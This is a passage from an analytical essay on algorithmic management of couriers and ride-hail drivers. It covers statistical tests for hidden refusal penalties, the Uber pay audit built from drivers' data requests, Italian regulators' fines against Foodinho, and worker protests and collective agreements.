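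An average response time that counts only closed appeals can make a slow operator look faster than it is. Suppose ten couriers appeal. Eight get an answer after three days, and two have been waiting for 40. The average for closed cases is three days, but counting the open cases at their current age raises it to 10.4. The operator should also publish the longest wait.

Only the random review finds mistakes that nobody complained about. In the earlier example, 947 of 1,000 sanctions went unappealed and 35 of those were wrong. A reviewer who re-examines 100 of the 947 and catches 80 per cent of mistakes will find about three. With three errors in 100, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.5 per cent, or about 6 to 80 people. With 12 errors in a sample of 400, the range narrows to about 15 to 50 people. Even if the reviewer found none in 100, the rate could still be as high as 3 per cent.

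As with appeals, the reviewer should hear from the person as well as read the file. At half an hour per case and €30 an hour, 100 reviews cost €1,500. The reviewer can also look into cases that seem suspicious, but she should count them separately, because including them would overstate the error rate.

### A test for hidden refusal penalties

Binns and colleagues discussed work data with 15 Uber drivers in Britain. One said that when no requests come in, a driver wonders, "is it because I just rejected two just now?" Fearing a penalty, the driver then feels forced to accept the next job, whether it suits or not, even if there is no penalty.

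Disclosure may not settle how a system treats refusals. Ola had to explain its system after the Amsterdam rulings. *Data Laws at Work* (Dubal, 2025) quotes its list of what it uses to match drivers with passengers, which includes "booking acceptance history" and "booking cancellation history". The list gives no weights, so a driver learns that refusals may count but not whether refusing has any consequences.

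An operator can look for a penalty in its own records:

1. Take a month of offers and note which ones couriers accepted and which they declined.
2. Start a one-hour clock when the courier is next free. After a refusal, that is immediately. After an accepted job, it is when she hands over the meal, because otherwise she would seem to get few offers only because she was busy.
3. Match each declined job with an accepted one whose clock started in the same district and the same quarter of an hour, for a courier with the same kind of vehicle.
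4. Compare the number of offers and the pay offered during that hour. Count only the kinds of job each courier usually accepts, so that sparing Ana the steep hill doesn't look like a penalty.

The matching matters because couriers decline more jobs when demand is high and another offer will soon arrive. In this invented example, there is a penalty at all times of day.

| Offers in the next hour | Busy periods | Quiet periods | All periods |
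|---|---|---|---|
| After an accepted job | 6 (400 jobs) | 2 (900 jobs) | 3.2 |
| After a declined job | 5 (600 jobs) | 1.5 (100 jobs) | 4.5 |

A refusal reduces the courier's offers by one in a busy period and by half an offer in a quiet one. But most refusals happen in busy periods, when there are more offers, so an analyst who looked only at the last column would conclude that refusing work leads to more offers.

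Comparisons can mislead even when they match couriers by district and time. A courier outside a concert hall at closing time can decline low-paying jobs because more offers are coming, while one four streets away accepts whatever she is offered. The extra offers to the courier who declined could hide a penalty. The test could also find a penalty that doesn't exist, because couriers may decline jobs when they have drifted to the edge of a district, where few offers arrive anyway.

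An experiment can settle whether an operator keeps its promise not to count refusals against couriers. For one month, the operator hides the refusals of a randomly chosen half of its couriers from the dispatch program. Both halves work in the same streets under the same demand, and on average they are equally choosy. If the couriers whose refusals are hidden get more offers or better pay per available hour, refusals count against people and the promise is false.

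A common rule of thumb for the number of couriers needed in each half is 16 × *s*² / *d*², where *s* is the typical spread between individuals and *d* is the smallest difference worth finding. If couriers' offers typically vary by 0.8 an hour around the average, a test for a penalty of 0.2 offers an hour needs 16 × 0.64 / 0.04, or 256 couriers in each half. It would detect a real penalty of that size about four times in five.

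An offer that the program withholds from Ana may go to Ben in the other half, which widens the gap between them by two offers even though she lost only one. The test therefore reliably shows whether a penalty exists but exaggerates its size. To measure the size, the operator can hide everyone's refusals in randomly chosen districts and compare those districts with the rest.

The other problem is grouping. Dubal explains that a company could use refusals to train its software and then sort drivers into groups that behave alike. Ana's file would contain no refusal score, but the program would still treat her as a choosy driver. The test will miss this unless the operator removes her refusals before the software forms the groups.

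A union with no access to the software can run a cruder version. Volunteers toss a coin before each shift, and on heads they decline the first three jobs they would otherwise have taken. All of them log the offers they receive during the next shift. The union should pay volunteers for the lost jobs and warn them that they will bear any penalty for declining.

### What drivers' data showed about Uber

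Outsiders can learn a lot even if the company doesn't cooperate. Binns and colleagues worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps people use their legal right to a copy of their data. Uber's replies to the data requests covered 258 UK drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each driver typically received 40 to 45 files. Fifteen drivers took part in a discussion session and helped choose what to measure, including pay, waiting time and acceptance rates.

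The audit compared the year before Uber introduced dynamic pricing, in early 2023, with the year after. Dynamic pricing sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. When waiting for requests is counted as work, as a British employment tribunal had decided it should be, average pay fell 14 per cent after inflation, from £22.20 to £19.06 an hour. Uber counts only time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one, and by that definition pay fell 3 per cent, from £37.01 to £35.91.

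Anyone looking for refusal penalties should use the tribunal's definition, because a driver who gets fewer requests mostly waits longer, and her pay per hour on the road might not change.

The averages also hid how unequally the change affected people. Uber had said that its share of fares remained stable at about 25 per cent, and the mean in the audit was consistent with this. But the median rose to 29 per cent, and Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips. Among 114 drivers who worked through both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. An operator that reports only the average effect of a new rule could miss that most workers are worse off.

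The audit can't prove that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay because, as Binns and colleagues acknowledge, demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed at the same time. Their sample is also small compared with the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and people who had already had trouble with Uber may have been more likely to join.

It also did not settle whether drivers got less work because they refused offers. Drivers whose pay held up tended to accept a slightly larger share of offers. Uber's software may have rewarded them for accepting, or they may have accepted more because they got better offers. Trip records can't separate these explanations unless somebody varies the rule at random.

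Much of the effort went into making the files usable. The payment records had no trip numbers, so the researchers had to match payments to trips by timestamp. One field changed meaning in February 2022, which left a one-year gap in the figures for Uber's share. An operator that wants outsiders to be able to check its work can give people one file with an ID number for every offer, including those they declined, and column names that stay the same.

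### The Italian orders against Foodinho

Regulators can compel companies to do things that drivers can only request. Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, ruled in 2021 against Foodinho, a food delivery company in the Glovo group. Foodinho ranked riders with an "excellence system" and distributed orders with a program called Jarvis, and its automated processing shut some riders out of work. According to GRC World Forums, the company had no procedure for riders to reach a person, give their side or contest such decisions.

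The authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million and ordered it to protect riders' rights and check the accuracy of its system. In a parallel case, it fined Deliveroo €2.5 million and told the company to verify its algorithms' results periodically, according to JD Supra. Regular review of decisions can therefore be a legal duty as well as good practice.

In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho another €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) reports that the company sent standardised messages to riders whose accounts it had closed or blocked. MLex's *Foodinho faces EUR5 million Italian GDPR fine* (2024) adds that riders still couldn't contest automated decisions, and that the company had tracked their location outside working hours.

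This time the authority's instructions were more specific. QuotidianoPiù (2024) reports that Foodinho had to rewrite its deactivation messages, assign trained staff to check the algorithm's decisions and prevent discriminatory use of customers' feedback. The company didn't contest these measures. It paid the fine at a reduced rate and got 90 more days to comply, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre.

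In this case the regulator had investigative powers that no rider has, but it acted slowly and its fines were modest. Garante Privacy (2024) recounts that a special unit of Italy's financial police inspected the company on six days between December 2022 and July 2023, with powers to demand documents and search databases. The order came 23 months after the first inspection, but a rider with a blocked account needs an answer within days. The 2021 fine covered about 19,000 riders and came to roughly €137 per rider. The 2024 fine came to at most €143 per rider before the reduction, although it was the second offence.

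### Objecting to a rule

An appeal can exempt one cargo bike courier from a rule about slow deliveries, but workers who want to change the rule for everybody first need to know what it is and when it changed. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* reconstructs the history of Uber's driver app from 275 release notes, about 50 press releases and news articles, and 167 videos by drivers. An operator could spare people this work by publishing a dated list of its rules with a reason for each change. If a language model manages staff, the list should include its written instructions.

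Suppose any ten couriers, or their representative, can file an objection to a rule, and the operator must answer within a month. The cargo bike couriers' representative asks for figures and learns that 36 of the 40 couriers flagged for slow riding last quarter were on cargo bikes, though only one courier in ten rides one. The operator can defend the rule or propose a new one that compares cargo bikes with each other. If the couriers disagree, the decision goes to a panel with equal numbers from both sides and a neutral chair. After three months, the operator reports how many people the new rule flagged.

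A vote among all couriers, like the one volunteers might use to decide who gets alerts, would work poorly here because nine in ten couriers don't ride cargo bikes and could keep the rule without being affected by it. A small group needs a procedure that lets it change a rule by making a good argument, even without a majority.

Collective agreements can make such a procedure binding. In Spain, Just Eat and two trade unions, UGT and CCOO, agreed on a joint "Algorithm Commission" and on workers' rights to information about their data. A Danish agreement for transport workers, including platform workers, bans tracking them by phone in their free time. Williams and Rani, researchers at the International Labour Organization (ILO), describe both agreements in *Resilience through resistance* (2026), which combines a decade of studies with the ILO's own surveys. They consider such gains easier to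 win where unions are already strong. Fewer than 3 per cent of the app-based taxi drivers in those surveys belonged to a union.

Workers without a union often start by pooling what they know. On Urban Company, an Indian platform for beauty and home services, workers posted screenshots of their earnings in different zones to a WhatsApp group and tried to work out the pay formula. This costs nothing, but managers later joined some of the workers' groups to identify and punish members. It is safer for an independent organisation to remove names before anyone analyses the data, as Worker Info Exchange did for the Uber audit.

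### Strikes, log-offs and informal resistance

Couriers can also object by withdrawing their work. Williams and Rani cite an index of 1,938 protests by platform workers in 57 countries between 2017 and 2022. Up to January 2020, log-offs and strikes were the most common form, at 38 per cent. In the ILO's surveys, only about 9 per cent of taxi drivers and 3 per cent of delivery workers had joined a group action, and about two thirds of those who joined had not yet got what they wanted. The surveys recruited people at places such as petrol stations and restaurants, so these shares are approximate.

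The Urban Company protests show that a public campaign can win concessions from a platform, but can also be hard on workers. They began in October 2021, after the platform blocked a worker's account and the worker attempted suicide. Early talks with 10 to 15 workers failed. After sit-ins, marches and road blockades, the company accepted 12 of 13 demands, including a limit on its commission and penalty-free cancellations.

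Some of the protesters then received legal notices, and others faced "shadow blocking", in which a worker's account stays open but the worker gets no jobs. Shadow blocking would show up immediately in the figures for offers and earnings. An operator should check these figures for people who join a strike, as it does for people who decline a job, and give the results to the workers' representatives.

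Most resistance is less visible. Urban Company's beauty workers used social media to pass unwanted jobs to colleagues, because declining them could bring a penalty. Williams and Rani see such tactics as a way for workers to recover from changes the platform imposes, but acknowledge that platforms retaliate.

In *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) ask whether workers who resist in this way end up strengthening the system. They held 37 interviews with 17 current and former managers from ten food and grocery delivery platforms. The managers described noticing something odd in the data, deciding whether it was gaming, fraud or a protest, and choosing a response.

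Couriers on one platform learned that its software raised the fee when nobody took a job, so they repeatedly turned jobs down and waited. The company capped fees at £45 and, if couriers kept rejecting an order for more than 15 minutes, told the customer that no riders were available. When couriers faked their location, the company released new versions of the app and planned to make them scan a code at the restaurant. These controls also apply to honest couriers. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that workers help to test and debug the software that manages them.

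The interviews support this conclusion only in part. Nobody can tell which controls the platforms would have introduced anyway, and 10 of the 17 managers worked, or had last worked, for the same company. The fee cap is also a weak example of defeat, because £45 is far above the price of an ordinary delivery and refusing a badly paid job could still push up the fee.

Managers treated open protest differently. One said of a strike that "the algorithm can't fix that", and the manager's company was willing to talk to unions that wanted to improve riders' situation. Another company has a team that meets protesting couriers to look for common ground. But strikes don't always hurt the companies. A manager put the loss from a strike before Valentine's Day at about 13,000, "peanuts" for the business. One platform's software automatically removes restaurants from the app when too few couriers are working,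 so customers may not notice the strike.

An operator that fixes only the loophole won't learn why couriers used it. When refusals jump in one district, the operator should look at the pay for those jobs and ask couriers why they are refusing before it changes the software.

### Individual rights and unequal power

Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, doubts that rights to information and consent can fix these problems. She argues that European data laws treat workers like consumers, although workers have to follow instructions and, as Anderson also pointed out, can't leave as easily as shoppers. Their consent therefore means little, and asking for data can feel risky. She thinks workers mostly need secure pay, secure jobs and dignity.

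Her other objection is that transparency mainly helps people enforce existing laws, while software creates harms that those laws don't forbid. A company may be allowed to pay two drivers differently for the same trip, as long as it pays everybody at least the minimum wage and doesn't discriminate. Software may also judge people against each other. If a warehouse dismisses the slowest quarter of its staff, knowing the rule can't protect everybody, because somebody will always be in that quarter. Knowing it may even make people exhaust themselves trying to stay out of it.

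Dubal's main evidence is the Amsterdam lawsuits. The drivers won, but Ola's rules had changed in the three years since the claim, and Uber paid penalties instead of fully explaining itself. James Farrar, the former driver who founded Worker Info Exchange, told her, "We understand the logic and then the rule changes." She concludes that lawmakers should ban harmful practices outright, and that software should not set wages, decide the rules for dismissal or dismiss anyone.

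*Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) adds some support from ordinary employment, based on interviews with 34 call centre workers in Britain and Greece. The workers tended to "see through" the technology and trace their problems to managers, company culture and the business model, so better explanations of the software wouldn't have solved them.

Individual rights have already helped some workers. Dubal reports that data requests got some dismissed workers their jobs back, though each request took a lot of time. Workers would still need these rights if dismissal by software were banned, because a human being can also close a courier's account by mistake, and the courier then needs to see the evidence and reply to it.

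When Farrar sued Uber to establish that he was a worker, the company told the tribunal that in one week he had worked 91 hours and refused 60 per cent of the rides it sent him. It presented the refusals as proof that he ran his own business. Farrar then found the company's guidance for new drivers, which described 1.4 to 1.5 trips an hour as productive, and he had completed far more than that. He won in the Supreme Court in 2021, and the case persuaded him that drivers needed their own data. The Uber pay audit exists because 258 people later together exercised an individual right.

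A law against refusal penalties also does little if nobody can detect them, and detecting them takes records of offers that only the company holds. Dubal accepts part of this. She wants companies to disclose data without waiting for requests, and to face public or independent audits. Her disagreement with defenders of individual rights is therefore mostly about what the law should do once people know the rule. Knowing the rule gives a courier little power to change it if she has no union, no other job and no regulator who acts quickly.

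For refusals, an operator can follow Dubal's advice without waiting for a law. If it tells Ana that declining one more job will cost her €24, it respects her right to know, but she still loses the money. The operator can prevent that loss with a contract that bars the dispatch and pay programs from using her refusals against her. It can then have the random test run every year by someone the couriers' representative chooses, and publish the result.
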